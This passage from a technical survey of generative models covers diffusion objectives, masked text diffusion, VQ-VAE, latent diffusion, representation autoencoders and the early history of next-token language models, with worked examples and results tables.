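After one takes logarithms and sums over the steps, the terms q(x_t|x₀) and q(x_{t−1}|x₀) cancel between neighbouring steps, except for the last. This leaves

−ELBO = KL(q(x_T|x₀)‖p(x_T)) + Σ_{t≥2} E_q[KL(q(x_{t−1}|x_t, x₀)‖p(x_{t−1}|x_t))] − E_q[log p(x₀|x₁)].

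The first term has no trainable parameters. The last term measures how well the decoder recovers the picture from its least noisy version. Each term in the sum compares the decoder's denoising step with the best step given the clean picture. Both steps are Gaussian distributions, so if the decoder's variance σ_t² is fixed, their KL divergence is the squared distance between their means divided by 2σ_t², plus a constant.

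Substituting the noising formula gives the correct mean as

[x_t − β_t ε/√(1 − a_t)] / √(1 − β_t).

The decoder knows everything here except ε. A network can therefore look at x_t and t, output a guess ε̂, and insert it into the same formula. The term for step t becomes

β_t² / [2σ_t²(1 − β_t)(1 − a_t)] × ‖ε − ε̂‖².

If β_t = σ_t² = 0.01 in the traced example, the correct mean is 0.146, only slightly above the current value of 0.134. The guess of −0.8 gives a mean of 0.144 and adds 0.0067 × 0.2² ≈ 0.0003 nats to the loss.

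A training step needs a picture, a random noise level, a noise sample and one run of the network. Generation is slower because it starts from pure noise and applies the network at every level from T down to 1, adding a little fresh noise after each step except the last.

Squared error made the early VAEs' images blurry, but in a diffusion model it blurs only the estimates made at high noise. Suppose a pixel is black (−1) or white (1) with equal probability. If its noisy value is 0.13 at a signal fraction of 0.25, the best estimate of the original is about 0.09, which is nearly grey. Instead of outputting this grey pixel, the model takes a small step, adds noise and estimates again. If these random steps have brought the noisy value to 0.5 by the time the signal fraction is 0.9, the estimate is over 0.999, which is almost exactly white.

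### The changes of 2020

Diffusion models remained fairly obscure until Ho, Jain and Abbeel (2020), in *Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models*, showed that they could generate high-quality images. They used 1,000 steps, with β_t rising from 0.0001 to 0.02, and one network for all noise levels. The network was a U-Net, which processes the picture at several resolutions and passes detail directly between matching layers. They trained it to predict the noise, and they dropped the weights from the ELBO:

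L_simple = E[‖ε − ε̂(x_t, t)‖²], with t chosen uniformly.

Weighting all steps equally shifts the emphasis of training from nearly clean pictures to noisier ones, where the network has to work out larger structure. With σ_t² = β_t, the ELBO's weight is about 0.27 at step 2, 0.005 at step 370 (where the signal fraction is about 0.25), and 0.01 at step 1,000.

The table compares results on CIFAR-10. Lower is better in both columns.

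| Model | Bits per dimension | FID |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse Transformer (autoregressive) | 2.80 | – |
| Very deep VAE | 2.87 | – |
| Gated PixelCNN (autoregressive) | 3.03 | 65.93 |
| Diffusion trained on the full ELBO | 3.70 | 13.51 |
| Diffusion trained on L_simple | 3.75 | 3.17 |
| StyleGAN2 + ADA (a GAN) | – | 3.26 |

The VAE and diffusion likelihoods are bounds, so the true values may be somewhat better. Even so, the diffusion model that matched the table's best GAN on image quality had a much worse likelihood than the PixelCNN, whose FID was about twenty times as high. Dropping the ELBO's weights made the likelihood bound worse by 0.05 bits per dimension, or about 154 bits per picture, but cut the FID by a factor of four. Ho and colleagues found that most of their model's code length described details too small to see.

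Predicting the noise made little difference by itself. Under the full ELBO, a network that predicted the mean of the next step had an FID of 13.22, about the same as the noise-predicting network's 13.51. Equal weights improved the FID greatly, but only with noise prediction. Mean prediction with equal weights trained unstably or gave poor samples. The FID of 3.17 was measured against the training pictures, as was standard, and it was 5.24 against the test pictures. On larger photographs, of 256 by 256 pixels, the method had an FID of 7.89 for churches and 4.90 for bedrooms.

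### The common losses as weighted ELBOs

L_simple looks like a departure from maximum likelihood, and later researchers introduced many other weightings. Kingma and Gao (2023), in *Understanding Diffusion Objectives as the ELBO with Simple Data Augmentation*, showed how these losses relate to the ELBO. They describe noise levels by the logarithm of the signal-to-noise ratio, λ = log[a/(1 − a)], which is −1.10 in the traced example. With many small steps, all the common losses take the form

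L_w = ½ ∫ w(λ) E[‖ε − ε̂‖²] dλ,

and differ only in the weighting w. The ELBO has w = 1 everywhere. The choice of how quickly to add noise affects how efficiently training estimates this integral, but apart from the two endpoints it does not change the integral itself.

Three noise levels are enough to see the main result. Let e₁, e₂ and e₃ be the prediction errors at low, medium and high noise, each with the factor it has in the ELBO. Up to constants, the negative ELBO of a picture with only low noise is e₁ + e₂ + e₃. If the picture already has medium noise, the model only has to account for the levels from there upwards, so the negative ELBO is e₂ + e₃. At high noise it is e₃ alone. Now take a loss with weights 0.2, 0.7 and 1:

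0.2e₁ + 0.7e₂ + e₃ = 0.2(e₁ + e₂ + e₃) + 0.5(e₂ + e₃) + 0.3e₃.

This is the average negative ELBO on a dataset in which 20% of the pictures have low noise, 50% medium noise and 30% high noise. The same rearrangement works for any number of levels. Kingma and Gao call a weighting monotonic if the weight never decreases as the noise increases. With such a weighting, the loss equals the negative ELBO on noise-perturbed data, up to constants. During training, the model receives the data's noise level as an input, and during generation this input is set to zero noise.

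With weights of 0.2, 1 and 0.5, the coefficient of e₃ in this rearrangement would be −0.5. The loss would still be a weighted combination of ELBOs, but a negative coefficient cannot be a share of a dataset. Noise prediction with the popular cosine schedule also gives some ELBOs negative coefficients, because its weighting of noise levels, 1/cosh(λ/2), is largest where signal and noise are equal and falls off on both sides.

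Kingma and Gao also tested monotonic weightings on 64×64 ImageNet images. Replacing the cosine-schedule weighting with a monotonic one improved the FID from 1.85 to 1.68 with one sampling method and from 1.55 to 1.46 with another. In EDM, a stronger system, the original non-monotonic weighting and a monotonic version both scored 1.43, so good images evidently do not require a monotonic weighting.

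The theorem does not show that a higher likelihood on clean pictures makes samples better, and the results from 2020 are evidence against that. It also does not explain why some weightings produce better pictures than others, and researchers still identify the better ones by comparing scores such as FID. Finally, it does not establish whether diffusion is better than other kinds of model. Kingma and Gao suggested training autoregressive models on the same noisy data and comparing their likelihoods, but left this experiment to future work.

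### Scores and flows

Two other research traditions arrived at nearly the same models. In the score-based view, the network learns the gradient of the log-density of the noisy data, known as the score. The score points in the direction in which a noisy picture becomes more probable. For a known x₀ it is

∇ log q(x_t|x₀) = −ε/√(1 − a_t).

In the traced example the score is 1/0.866 = 1.15, which is positive because the noise has pushed the value down to 0.134, below its mean of 1. Multiplying a noise prediction by −1/√(1 − a_t) turns it into a score, so a network that predicts one also predicts the other. A network trained with squared error learns the average of this score over all the clean pictures that could have produced x_t, which is the score of the noisy data as a whole.

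Flow matching instead describes generation as movement. In its simplest form, it connects a picture x₀ and a noise sample ε with a straight line, x_t = (1 − t)x₀ + tε, where t runs from 0 to 1. The velocity along this line is ε − x₀. If x₀ = 2 and ε = −1, the velocity is −3, so moving back from the noise for one unit of time gives −1 + 3 = 2. Many lines can cross at the same point, and the network learns the average velocity there. To generate a picture, the sampler starts from noise and follows the learned velocities back to t = 0 by solving a differential equation, without adding fresh noise.

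Given x_t and its noise level, any one of the noise, the clean picture and the velocity is enough to calculate the other two. Flow matching with straight lines is therefore a noise-prediction loss with its own weighting, which Kingma and Gao calculate as e^(−λ/2), a monotonic function. *The Principles of Diffusion Models* treats the variational, score-based and flow-based views as mathematically equivalent descriptions of how one distribution gradually changes into another. Noisy and noise-free sampling give the same distribution at every noise level if the predictions are exact and the steps are small enough, but they can give different results with an imperfect network and few steps.

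### Diffusion for text

Adding a little Gaussian noise to a word has no obvious meaning. Pauline and colleagues describe two common alternatives: uniform diffusion, which replaces tokens with random ones, and masked diffusion, which replaces them with a mask symbol. Masking resembles the pretraining of BERT, a 2018 language model that learned to fill in hidden words. BERT was trained with a fixed proportion of tokens hidden, while a masked diffusion model is trained at every proportion, so it can generate text starting from only masks.

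At noise level t, between 0 and 1, the program masks each token independently with probability t. The network sees the damaged text and gives probabilities for the token at each masked position. Unmasked tokens are already correct and contribute nothing to the KL terms. As the steps become very small, the bound becomes

−log p(x) ≤ ∫₀¹ (1/t) E[Σ −log p(xᵢ | damaged text)] dt,

where the sum runs over the masked positions. The factor 1/t compensates for the smaller number of masked tokens at low noise. This gives masked diffusion a likelihood bound that researchers can compare with an autoregressive model's exact likelihood.

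For a text of two tokens, the integral is the average of two losses, one from predicting the first token and then the second, and the other from predicting them in the opposite order. For longer texts, the bound averages over all possible orders. A masked diffusion model therefore has to learn to predict tokens in every order, which is harder than learning to predict them left to right but lets the model use context on both sides of a gap.

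The model can also fill in several tokens at once. This is faster but can reduce quality, because the usual reverse step chooses the tokens independently given the damaged text. Suppose half the texts in a dataset are "New York" and half are "Los Angeles". Starting from two masks, a perfect network gives "New" and "Los" a probability of ½ each in the first position, and "York" and "Angeles" ½ each in the second. If it fills both positions in one step, half of its outputs are "New Angeles" or "Los York", whereas filling them one at a time makes every output correct. The network's bound for this dataset is 1 bit, equal to the true entropy, so even a perfect likelihood does not prevent errors from taking too few steps.

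Fewer steps do not make generation proportionally faster. An autoregressive transformer can store and reuse its computations for earlier tokens because later tokens do not affect them. In a basic masked diffusion model, each newly filled token can change the computations at all the other positions, so the model cannot simply reuse them.

By 2025, diffusion language models were competitive with autoregressive ones on some tests. Nie and colleagues trained LLaDA, a masked diffusion model with 8 billion parameters, on 2.3 trillion tokens. They reported that it answered 65.9% of the MMLU exam questions correctly, against 65.4% for Llama 3 8B, an autoregressive model trained on about 15 trillion tokens. LLaDA did better on school mathematics and worse on several common-sense tests. The two models learned from different data, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the training objective.

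Companies made the clearest claims about speed. In May 2025 Google DeepMind reported that its experimental Gemini Diffusion, which generates tokens in parallel, produced 1,479 per second, not counting the delay before it started. It nearly matched Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite, a small autoregressive model from the same company, on the short programs of the HumanEval test (89.6% against 90.2%). It did much worse on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult questions that demand scientific knowledge and reasoning (40.4% against 56.5%).

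## Generating in a compressed space: from VQ-VAE to latent diffusion

In a pixel diffusion model, every denoising step processes the whole picture. Most of that work goes into fine detail, just as a likelihood model of small photographs uses thousands of bits for texture and only a few for what the picture shows. Developers can avoid much of this work by first training an autoencoder that compresses pictures into codes, and then training a generative model on the codes. To make a new picture, they sample a code from the generative model and run the decoder once.

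This two-stage method also provides a distribution p(z) from which to draw codes, which a plain autoencoder lacks. The codes can be discrete, which suits transformers built for text, or continuous, which suits diffusion.

### VQ-VAE and its codebook

Van den Oord and colleagues introduced the vector-quantised VAE (VQ-VAE) in *Neural Discrete Representation Learning* (2017). It has a codebook of K learned vectors. The encoder turns a picture into a grid of vectors, and the model replaces each one with the nearest codebook entry. The decoder receives only these entries, so a grid of their integer indices fully describes its input. A colour picture of 128 by 128 pixels, at 8 bits per value, takes 393,216 bits. A 32-by-32 grid of indices into a 512-entry codebook takes 1,024 × 9 = 9,216 bits, about 43 times fewer.

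Suppose the encoder outputs z_e = (0.9, 0.7) at one position and the codebook contains (0, 0), (1, 1) and (2, 0). The squared distances from z_e to these vectors are 1.30, 0.10 and 1.70, so the decoder receives the nearest one, z_q = (1, 1).

This lookup blocks the gradient because a small change in z_e usually leaves the choice of entry unchanged. Reparameterisation does not work for discrete choices, so VQ-VAE copies the gradient from the decoder's input to the encoder's output. If the reconstruction loss has gradient (0.4, −0.2) at the decoder's input (1, 1), the program passes that same gradient to the encoder as though the decoder had received (0.9, 0.7). *Variable-rate discrete representation learning* (2021) notes that this gives the encoder a biased gradient but works well anyway.

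The full loss at one grid position, with e for the chosen entry, is

L = −log p(x|z_q) + ‖sg[z_e] − e‖² + β‖z_e − sg[e]‖²,

where sg ("stop gradient") tells the program to treat a quantity as a constant. The reconstruction term trains the decoder and, through the copied gradient, the encoder. It cannot train the codebook, because the copied gradient bypasses it. The codebook term therefore moves the entry (1, 1) towards (0.9, 0.7), and over many pictures each entry settles near the average of the encoder outputs assigned to it.

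The last term, the commitment loss, pulls the encoder's output towards the entry. With β = 0.25, this pull is a quarter as strong as the pull on the entry towards the output. According to *Unsupervised speech representation learning using WaveNet autoencoders* (2019), training can diverge without the commitment loss because the encoder's outputs can grow without limit.

VQ-VAE's loss has no KL term because the KL divergence is constant and so does not affect training. At each position, the encoder gives probability 1 to one of the K codebook entries, and during training the prior gives every entry probability 1/K. The divergence is therefore log K for any picture, or 9 bits per position with 512 entries. The encoder cannot reduce it by ignoring the picture, which removes the usual incentive for posterior collapse. The textbook *Generative Models* (2026) counts VQ-VAE as a VAE because it still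 has a prior, an ELBO and an encoder that gives a posterior.

A uniform prior can't generate coherent images, however, because 1,024 independently chosen entries would decode to a jumble. In the second stage, developers freeze the autoencoder, convert every training picture to integers and train an autoregressive model to predict each integer from those before it. Van den Oord and colleagues used a PixelCNN as the autoregressive model, and *Applying generative neural networks for fast simulations of the ALICE (CERN) experiment* (2024) reports that transformers have since become the usual choice.

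### Image tokens for a transformer: DALL-E and VQGAN

OpenAI's DALL-E, announced in January 2021, applied this method to pictures with captions. Its autoencoder turned a 256-by-256-pixel picture into a 32-by-32 grid of tokens from a vocabulary of 8,192. During training, it used a weighted mixture of codebook entries instead of selecting a single entry, so ordinary gradients could pass through. A transformer learned to predict the next token in a sequence of up to 256 caption tokens followed by the 1,024 image tokens. To illustrate a new caption, the transformer generated image tokens from the caption tokens, and the decoder turned the image tokens into pixels.

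The training objective was therefore the same as a language model's, with part of the vocabulary representing pieces of pictures. However, generation was slow. Tselepi, Sestito and colleagues (2026) point out in *Vision-centric generative AI models* that each token needs its own pass through the network, so one picture took 1,024 passes.

Compression also discards detail, and a decoder trained on squared error blurs whatever the code leaves out. VQGAN, which Esser and colleagues published around the same time, kept the codebook but changed the reconstruction loss. It added a perceptual loss, which compares the features that a pretrained image network extracts from the original and the reconstruction, and a GAN discriminator, which classifies small patches of the picture as real or reconstructed. The decoder can then produce one plausible arrangement of blades of grass instead of a green blur.

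These blades of grass may not be where they were in the original. This doesn't matter for grass, but invented strokes make small print unreadable. The new losses also break the link to maximum likelihood, because neither the perceptual term nor the discriminator's term is the log-probability of the picture.

### Latent diffusion

Rombach and colleagues kept VQGAN's losses and replaced the token-by-token generator with a diffusion model. *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models* (2021), which they presented at a conference in 2022, describes an encoder that divides the height and width of a picture by a factor f. The autoencoder of Stable Diffusion, the openly released system that followed, uses f = 8 and stores four numbers at each position. A 256-by-256 colour picture has 256 × 256 × 3 = 196,608 numbers and its code has 32 × 32 × 4 = 4,096, a 48-fold reduction. (The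 reduction in bits is smaller if the code's numbers need more precision than 8-bit pixels.)

The diffusion model learns to predict noise as before, but it works on the code instead of the picture and takes the caption as an extra input. Each denoising step updates all 4,096 numbers together. Rombach and colleagues argue that because the diffusion model can use the code's two-dimensional layout, the autoencoder can compress mildly and reconstruct very well. An autoregressive transformer needs stronger compression to keep its sequences short.

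In 2023 Peebles and Xie replaced the U-Net with a transformer, creating the diffusion transformer (DiT). It cuts the 32-by-32 code into patches of 2 by 2 positions, which gives 256 tokens of 16 numbers each, and processes them all at once. *Diffusion Transformers with Representation Autoencoders* (Zheng, Ma and colleagues, 2025) lists an FID of 9.62 for DiT on ImageNet at 256 by 256 pixels, against 10.94 for ADM, an earlier diffusion model that works on pixels. With guidance, the scores fall to 2.27 and 3.94. Guidance usually means running the network with and without the class label and exaggerating the difference between the two predictions, which makes the pictures more typical of their class.

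### How variational the autoencoder still is

Stable Diffusion's autoencoder has the parts of a VAE, including a Gaussian encoder and a KL term, but the KL term has a weight of only 10⁻⁶, compared with 1 in the ELBO.

In the earlier one-number example, with prior N(0, 1), decoder N(z, 1) and x = 2, the best encoder output for a KL weight β is μ = 2/(1 + β) and σ² = β/(1 + β).

| KL weight β | Best μ | Best σ | Ordinary ELBO |
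|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.000 | 0.707 | −2.266 |
| 0.01 | 1.980 | 0.100 | −4.697 |
| 10⁻⁶ | 2.000 | 0.001 | −9.327 |

With a KL weight of 10⁻⁶, the encoder outputs practically a single point for each input, as a plain autoencoder does. The ELBO is then about 7 nats below the true log-likelihood of −2.266, so the model would be a poor VAE when judged by the ELBO, the VAE's original training objective.

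Rombach and colleagues call their KL penalty "slight" and say they use it to avoid latent spaces with arbitrarily high variance. Diffusion needs the variance limited because its noise has a fixed scale. If codes had a standard deviation of 100, then even at a signal fraction of 0.01 the signal would have a standard deviation of 10 against about 1 for the noise, and the model would hardly ever train on heavily damaged codes. The small KL term does not bring the codes all the way to the VAE's prior, which nobody samples from to generate pictures. In Stable Diffusion the codes have a standard deviation of about 5.5, and the model multiplies them by 0.18215 to bring it near 1.

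The two stages together come closer to a full variational model. With a learned prior, the ELBO is

E_q[log p(x|z)] + E_q[log p(z)] − E_q[log q(z|x)].

Once the autoencoder is frozen, only the middle term can change, and training a diffusion model with its loss weighted as in the ELBO raises a lower bound on that term. The second stage therefore fits the prior to the codes, whereas the original VAE fitted the codes to a fixed prior. The first stage still uses perceptual and adversarial losses, so the system as a whole does not maximise a bound on the likelihood of images. Stable Diffusion's autoencoder is in effect a plain autoencoder with a little noise added to its codes and a loose limit on their scale.

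### Representation autoencoders

A code can allow good reconstruction and still be hard to model. In *Latent Diffusion Model without Variational Autoencoder*, Shi, Wang and colleagues (2025) found that a standard VAE's latent space thoroughly mixes the codes for different kinds of object. If the lines from noise to dog codes and to lorry codes cross everywhere, the average velocities that flow matching learns are ambiguous, so training is harder and sampling needs more steps.

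In October 2025, Zheng and colleagues proposed the representation autoencoder (RAE), which replaces the VAE's encoder with a frozen, pretrained image encoder. The default is DINOv2, which learned its features from unlabelled photographs. They train only the decoder, using the usual pixel, perceptual and adversarial losses. Many researchers had assumed that such encoders discard too much detail for reconstruction and that their codes are too large for diffusion. The DINOv2 code has 256 tokens of 768 numbers each, or 196,608 numbers in all, as many as the picture itself.

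The table compares this autoencoder with Stable Diffusion's on ImageNet. Reconstruction FID compares reconstructed pictures with the originals. The linear probe is a simple classifier trained on the frozen codes to predict which of 1,000 classes an image belongs to.

| Autoencoder | Reconstruction FID | Linear-probe accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion's VAE | 0.62 | 8.0% |
| RAE with DINOv2 | 0.49 | 84.5% |

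The accuracy of 8.0% is above chance (0.1%) but very low for a code that holds enough information to redraw the picture. Learning to reconstruct pictures did not make their content easy to read from the code. Reconstruction quality also does not predict how well diffusion will work on a code. An RAE built on another encoder, MAE, had a reconstruction FID of only 0.16, yet Zheng and colleagues got their best generated pictures with DINOv2.

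The standard diffusion transformer did much worse on these codes than on the VAE's. After 80 passes through ImageNet, its largest version reached a generation FID of 23.08 on these codes and 7.13 on the VAE's. The smallest version scored 215.76 and 51.74, respectively.

Zheng and colleagues traced part of the failure to the width of the network, the number of values it keeps for each token. Diffusion adds independent noise in all 768 directions of a token, and the network has to predict it. A network of width d can cover at most d of a token's n directions, so when it trains on a single picture, its average squared error cannot fall below (n − d)/n. With a width of 384 and tokens of 768 numbers, this limit is 0.5, and the measured loss was 0.52. With a width of 768 and tokens of 1,024, the limit is 0.25, and the loss was 0.27. Doubling the depth of a narrow network barely helped.

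The largest transformer was already wide enough, and its main problem was the noise schedule. If 48 numbers all carried the same quantity, averaging them would reduce the noise by a factor of √48 ≈ 6.9, so a noise level that nearly destroys a small code may leave a large one easy to read. The RAE code is 48 times as large as the VAE's 4,096 numbers. Zheng and colleagues therefore changed each noise level t, which runs from 0 for a clean code to 1 for pure noise, to

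t′ = αt / (1 + (α − 1)t), with α = √48.

This multiplies the ratio of noise to signal, t/(1 − t), by α. The old midpoint, t = 0.5, becomes t = 0.87, so much more of the training is on heavily noised codes.

They also trained the decoder on slightly noisy codes, because a diffusion model's outputs are never quite clean, and added a shallow but very wide module at the end of the transformer. The table gives generation FID without guidance after 80 passes through the training data, with each change added to the ones above it.

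| Model and code | Generation FID |
|---|---|
| Standard transformer, VAE codes | 7.13 |
| Standard transformer, RAE codes | 23.08 |
| With the shifted noise schedule | 4.81 |
| With a decoder trained on noisy codes | 4.28 |
| With the wide output module | 2.16 |

After 800 passes the FID was 1.51, or 1.13 with guidance. The improvement depends on the DINOv2 code as well as the wide module. The module worsened the FID to 11.70 on the VAE's codes. It helped on raw pixels cut into tokens of the same size, 768 numbers each, but the FID was still 30.56, so the organisation of the DINOv2 code matters as well as its size.

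Zheng and colleagues concluded that RAEs "should be the new default" for training diffusion transformers. Their evidence for faster training is strong, but their evidence for better final pictures is weaker. The best VAE-based system in their comparison, REPA-E, used a VAE that was tuned to match pretrained features, and it scored an FID of 1.70 without guidance and 1.15 with it. They found that generating equal numbers of pictures per class, instead of choosing classes at random, can shift FID by about 0.1, which is more than the 0.02 difference between the two systems with guidance. The RAE system also had a larger diffusion model, with 839 million parameters against 675 million, and its encoder had the benefit of earlier training.

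Shi and colleagues proposed a similar system in the same month but were less confident that a frozen encoder is enough. They added a small trainable encoder beside DINOv3, the successor to DINOv2, to record the colour and fine detail that DINOv3's features miss. Without the added encoder, their reconstructions were visibly worse.

### The dispute in 2026

ImageNet has 1,000 classes and mostly one main object per picture, so results on it didn't show whether RAEs would work for free-form captions. Tong, Zheng and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Scaling Text-to-Image Diffusion Transformers with Representation Autoencoders*, using diffusion transformers of 0.5 to 9.8 billion parameters. They compared an RAE with the VAE of FLUX, a strong image generator from Black Forest Labs, and kept the training otherwise the same. On GenEval, which checks whether pictures contain the requested objects,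 a 2.4-billion-parameter transformer scored 49.5 with the RAE and 39.6 with the VAE. The RAE outperformed the VAE at every size and reached the VAE's level about four times as fast.

The RAE's encoder in this test, SigLIP-2, had learned from captioned pictures, which might have given it an unfair advantage at following captions, but an encoder trained without text still scored 46.0. During fine-tuning on a small, high-quality dataset, the VAE-based model deteriorated sharply after 64 passes, while the RAE-based one declined only slightly by 256. Removing the shifted noise schedule still lowered GenEval from 49.6 to 23.6. The wide module added 11.2 points for the smallest transformer but little for larger ones, and training the decoder on noisy codes eventually made almost no difference.

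The FLUX VAE reconstructed pictures better, with an FID of 0.288 on ImageNet against 0.435 for the RAE. The gap was wider on pictures of text, at 0.638 against 1.621, even though Tong and colleagues had added such pictures to the RAE decoder's training data. Reconstruction FID may also overstate how well RAEs reconstruct pictures. It compares statistics over whole sets of pictures, so a decoder can score well by inventing convincing texture. *RAE-AR* (2026) found that RAEs roughly matched VAEs on this score but did worse on PSNR and SSIM, which compare each picture directly with its original. *Improving Reconstruction of Representation Autoencoder* (2026) attributes the loss of detail to the encoders' training, which favours recognising content over recording it exactly.

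In *Improved Baselines with Representation Autoencoders*, Singh, Zheng and colleagues (2026), two of whom also worked on the original RAE, acknowledged that its reconstructions were worse than those of specialised VAEs. To improve them without changing the encoder, they used the sum of its last K layers as the code, because earlier layers retain more detail than the last one. With K = 23, PSNR rose from 18.93 to 27.03 decibels, so the average squared pixel error fell by a factor of about 6.5.

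However, adding layers made the code harder to generate. Without guidance, the generation FID was 1.50 with one layer, 1.65 with seven and 3.01 with 23. With seven layers and a new form of guidance, FID fell to 1.06 after only 80 passes. Singh and colleagues suggest that small FID improvements at this level are a poor guide to practical use, and they propose measuring training speed instead. In their text-to-image test, the new version scored 62.4 on GenEval after pretraining, against 41.7 for the FLUX VAE. After fine-tuning the gap narrowed to 82.7 against 78.3, so much of the advantage in that test was in how quickly the model learned.

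In *Laminating Representation Autoencoders for Efficient Diffusion*, Calvo-González and Fleuret (2026) brought back compression by training a VAE on DINOv2's features instead of on pixels. It compresses 256 tokens of 768 numbers each into 32 tokens of 128, for a total of 4,096 numbers, the same as in Stable Diffusion's code. They kept a KL term to control the scale of the codes, with a weight of 10⁻⁶ for a code of 512 numbers and proportionally less for larger codes. Larger weights made the autoencoder collapse. A diffusion transformer on these codes needed about an eighth of the computation per pass and reached a guided FID of 1.85. This is worse than the RAE's 1.13, and they call their results preliminary.

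In *Vision Foundation Models as Generalist Tokenizers for Image Generation*, Zheng, Han and colleagues (2026) also compress the features of a frozen encoder, and train their decoder to restore both the features and the image. Their system can produce either continuous codes for diffusion or discrete tokens for a transformer. The best guided FIDs they report are 1.25 with diffusion and 1.36 with a transformer. Since one system can use both a VAE and a pretrained encoder, researchers don't always have to choose between them.

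### What current systems disclose

Developers of large open systems were still building VAEs in 2026. The *Qwen-Image-VAE-2.0 Technical Report* (2026), from Alibaba's Qwen team, describes VAEs that divide an image's height and width by 16 or 32 instead of the usual 8. For a 1,024 by 1,024 pixel image, a factor of 32 leaves 1,024 positions instead of 16,384. The Qwen team stored more numbers at each position to make up for having fewer positions, and reports that small text stays legible.

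Black Forest Labs' FLUX.2 also uses a known VAE that other researchers can test, but *RoAR-VAE* (2026) notes that the company has not disclosed the VAE's training data or recipe. *i1* (2026), an open recipe for text-to-image models, compared three VAEs under the same training. VA-VAE, an academic design that aligns its codes with pretrained features, did best on DPG-Bench, which tests how well a model follows detailed prompts. It scored 85.07, against 84.66 for FLUX.2's VAE and 83.29 for Qwen-Image's. It came last at rendering long passages of text in images, scoring 0.126 against 0.211 for FLUX.2's and 0.266 for Qwen-Image's. VA-VAE was trained only on ImageNet, which contains few pictures of text, so its training data may explain the low score better than its design does.

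Tencent's HunyuanImage 3.0 also uses a VAE, which was trained partly to match pretrained features, according to Tong and colleagues. Alibaba's Wan, Lightricks' LTX-Video and Zhipu's CogVideoX are open video systems with published VAEs that compress video in time as well as in height and width.

Companies with closed systems have published much less. In its 2024 report on the video generator Sora, OpenAI mentioned a network that compresses video into a latent space, but gave neither its design nor its size. Google reported in 2025 that Veo 3 runs latent diffusion on the codes of separate autoencoders for video and sound, but also gave no details. OpenAI described GPT-4o's 2025 image generator as autoregressive and did not disclose how it represents images. Midjourney had published no technical description of its image models by 2025. Later models from these companies may work differently.

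## Next-token prediction and the case for general ability

GPT models, the family of language models that OpenAI began in 2018, share the VAE's aim of maximum likelihood. They can compute the exact probability of any text, so they need no lower bound. They also have no encoder that outputs a distribution over codes, no prior to draw codes from and no KL penalty.

### The objective

The calculation uses the chain rule of probability. For a text of T tokens,

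p(x₁, …, x_T) = p(x₁) · p(x₂|x₁) · … · p(x_T|x₁, …, x_{T−1}).

A network that gives the probability of each next token, like the decoder in the early text VAEs, is a complete generative model even without a latent variable.

Aboulalaâ (2026), in *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models*, describes how a network produces these probabilities. It compresses the preceding tokens into a vector h of some thousands of numbers, and it stores a vector u_v of the same length for every token v in its vocabulary. The score of v is the inner product z_v = h·u_v. The softmax function then turns the scores into positive numbers that add up to 1:

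p(v|context) = exp(z_v) / Σ_u exp(z_u).

Contexts with similar continuations end up with similar vectors h, so what the network learns in one context carries over to contexts that were not in its training data. Almost every long context is new, so a table of counts would have no entry for it.

The loss of a text is the negative logarithm of its probability. The chain rule splits this loss into one term per token, so the loss of "Dogs bark loudly" has three terms if each word is one token.

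| Token | Preceding tokens | Model's probability | Loss in bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dogs | none | 1/1,024 | 10 |
| bark | Dogs | 1/16 | 4 |
| loudly | Dogs bark | 1/8 | 3 |

The sentence has a probability of 1/131,072 and a loss of 17 bits, an average of 5.67 bits or 3.93 nats per token. (A model that must also predict where the text ends adds a fourth term.) With the loss in nats, its gradient with respect to a token's score is the probability the model gave that token, minus 1 if the token is the one that occurred. At the last position, the gradient for "loudly" is 1/8 − 1 = −7/8, so a training step raises its score. If the model gave "at" a probability of 1/2, the gradient for "at" is 1/2, and the step lowers its score.

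During training the network always receives the real preceding tokens, and a transformer computes the losses at all positions in one pass. To generate text, a program draws a token from the model's distribution, adds it to the context and runs the network again.

Aboulalaâ points out that fitting the distribution of whole texts amounts to fitting every next-token distribution at once, each weighted by how often its context occurs, so rare contexts have little effect on the loss. Aboulalaâ also notes that no term in the loss refers to the world, so a high probability means that a text is typical, whether or not it is correct.

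### From recurrent networks to GPT-3

In *Semi-supervised Sequence Learning*, Dai and Le (2015) trained LSTMs, recurrent networks with memory cells that help them keep information over long texts, to predict the next word. They then used the resulting weights as the starting point for supervised training of text classifiers. They compared this method with starting from the weights of a sequence autoencoder, which encodes a text as one vector and then reproduces the text from that vector. The table gives the percentage of test documents each classifier misclassified.

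| Dataset | No pretraining | Next-word prediction | Sequence autoencoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB film reviews | 13.50 | 7.64 | 7.24 |
| Rotten Tomatoes (single sentences) | 20.3 | 21.7 | 20.3 |
| 20 Newsgroups emails | 18.0 | 15.3 | 15.6 |

The paper's main text gives 8.98% instead of 7.64% for next-word prediction on IMDB. Pretraining helped on long documents, where LSTMs were otherwise hard to train, but it did not help on the short sentences until Dai and Le added outside data. Pretraining the autoencoder on 7.9 million Amazon film reviews cut the Rotten Tomatoes error to 16.7%. Next-word prediction had no clear advantage over autoencoding at this stage, and Dai and Le suspected that it teaches a network only about the next few words.

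Two years later, Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever (2017), in *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment*, found that next-token prediction could teach a network much more. They trained an LSTM with 4,096 units for a month to predict the next byte, roughly the next character, of 82 million Amazon reviews. Although the training used no sentiment labels, one unit tracked whether a review was favourable. A threshold on that unit's value classified 92.30% of IMDB reviews correctly, while a classifier using all 4,096 units reached 92.88%. Presumably the unit developed because favourable and hostile reviews continue differently, so tracking the difference lowers the loss. When Radford and colleagues held the unit at a positive or negative value, the network generated reviews with the matching sentiment.

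The same network did poorly on text unlike its training data. When it rated how closely two sentences are related, its ratings had a correlation of 0.792 with human ratings, against 0.868 for a supervised model. The sentences described pictures and videos, and sentences like "A sea turtle is hunting for fish" seldom occur in product reviews.

In 2018, Radford, Narasimhan and colleagues described the model now called GPT in *Improving Language Understanding by Generative Pre-Training*. They pretrained a transformer on varied text, then fine-tuned it for each task with hardly any change to its design. It beat the best earlier results on 9 of 12 tasks, and most of those results had come from systems built for a single task. Later that year Google released BERT, which predicts hidden tokens from the words on both sides. Using both sides suits classification, but BERT's loss is not the negative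 log-likelihood of a text, and BERT can't generate text without adaptation.

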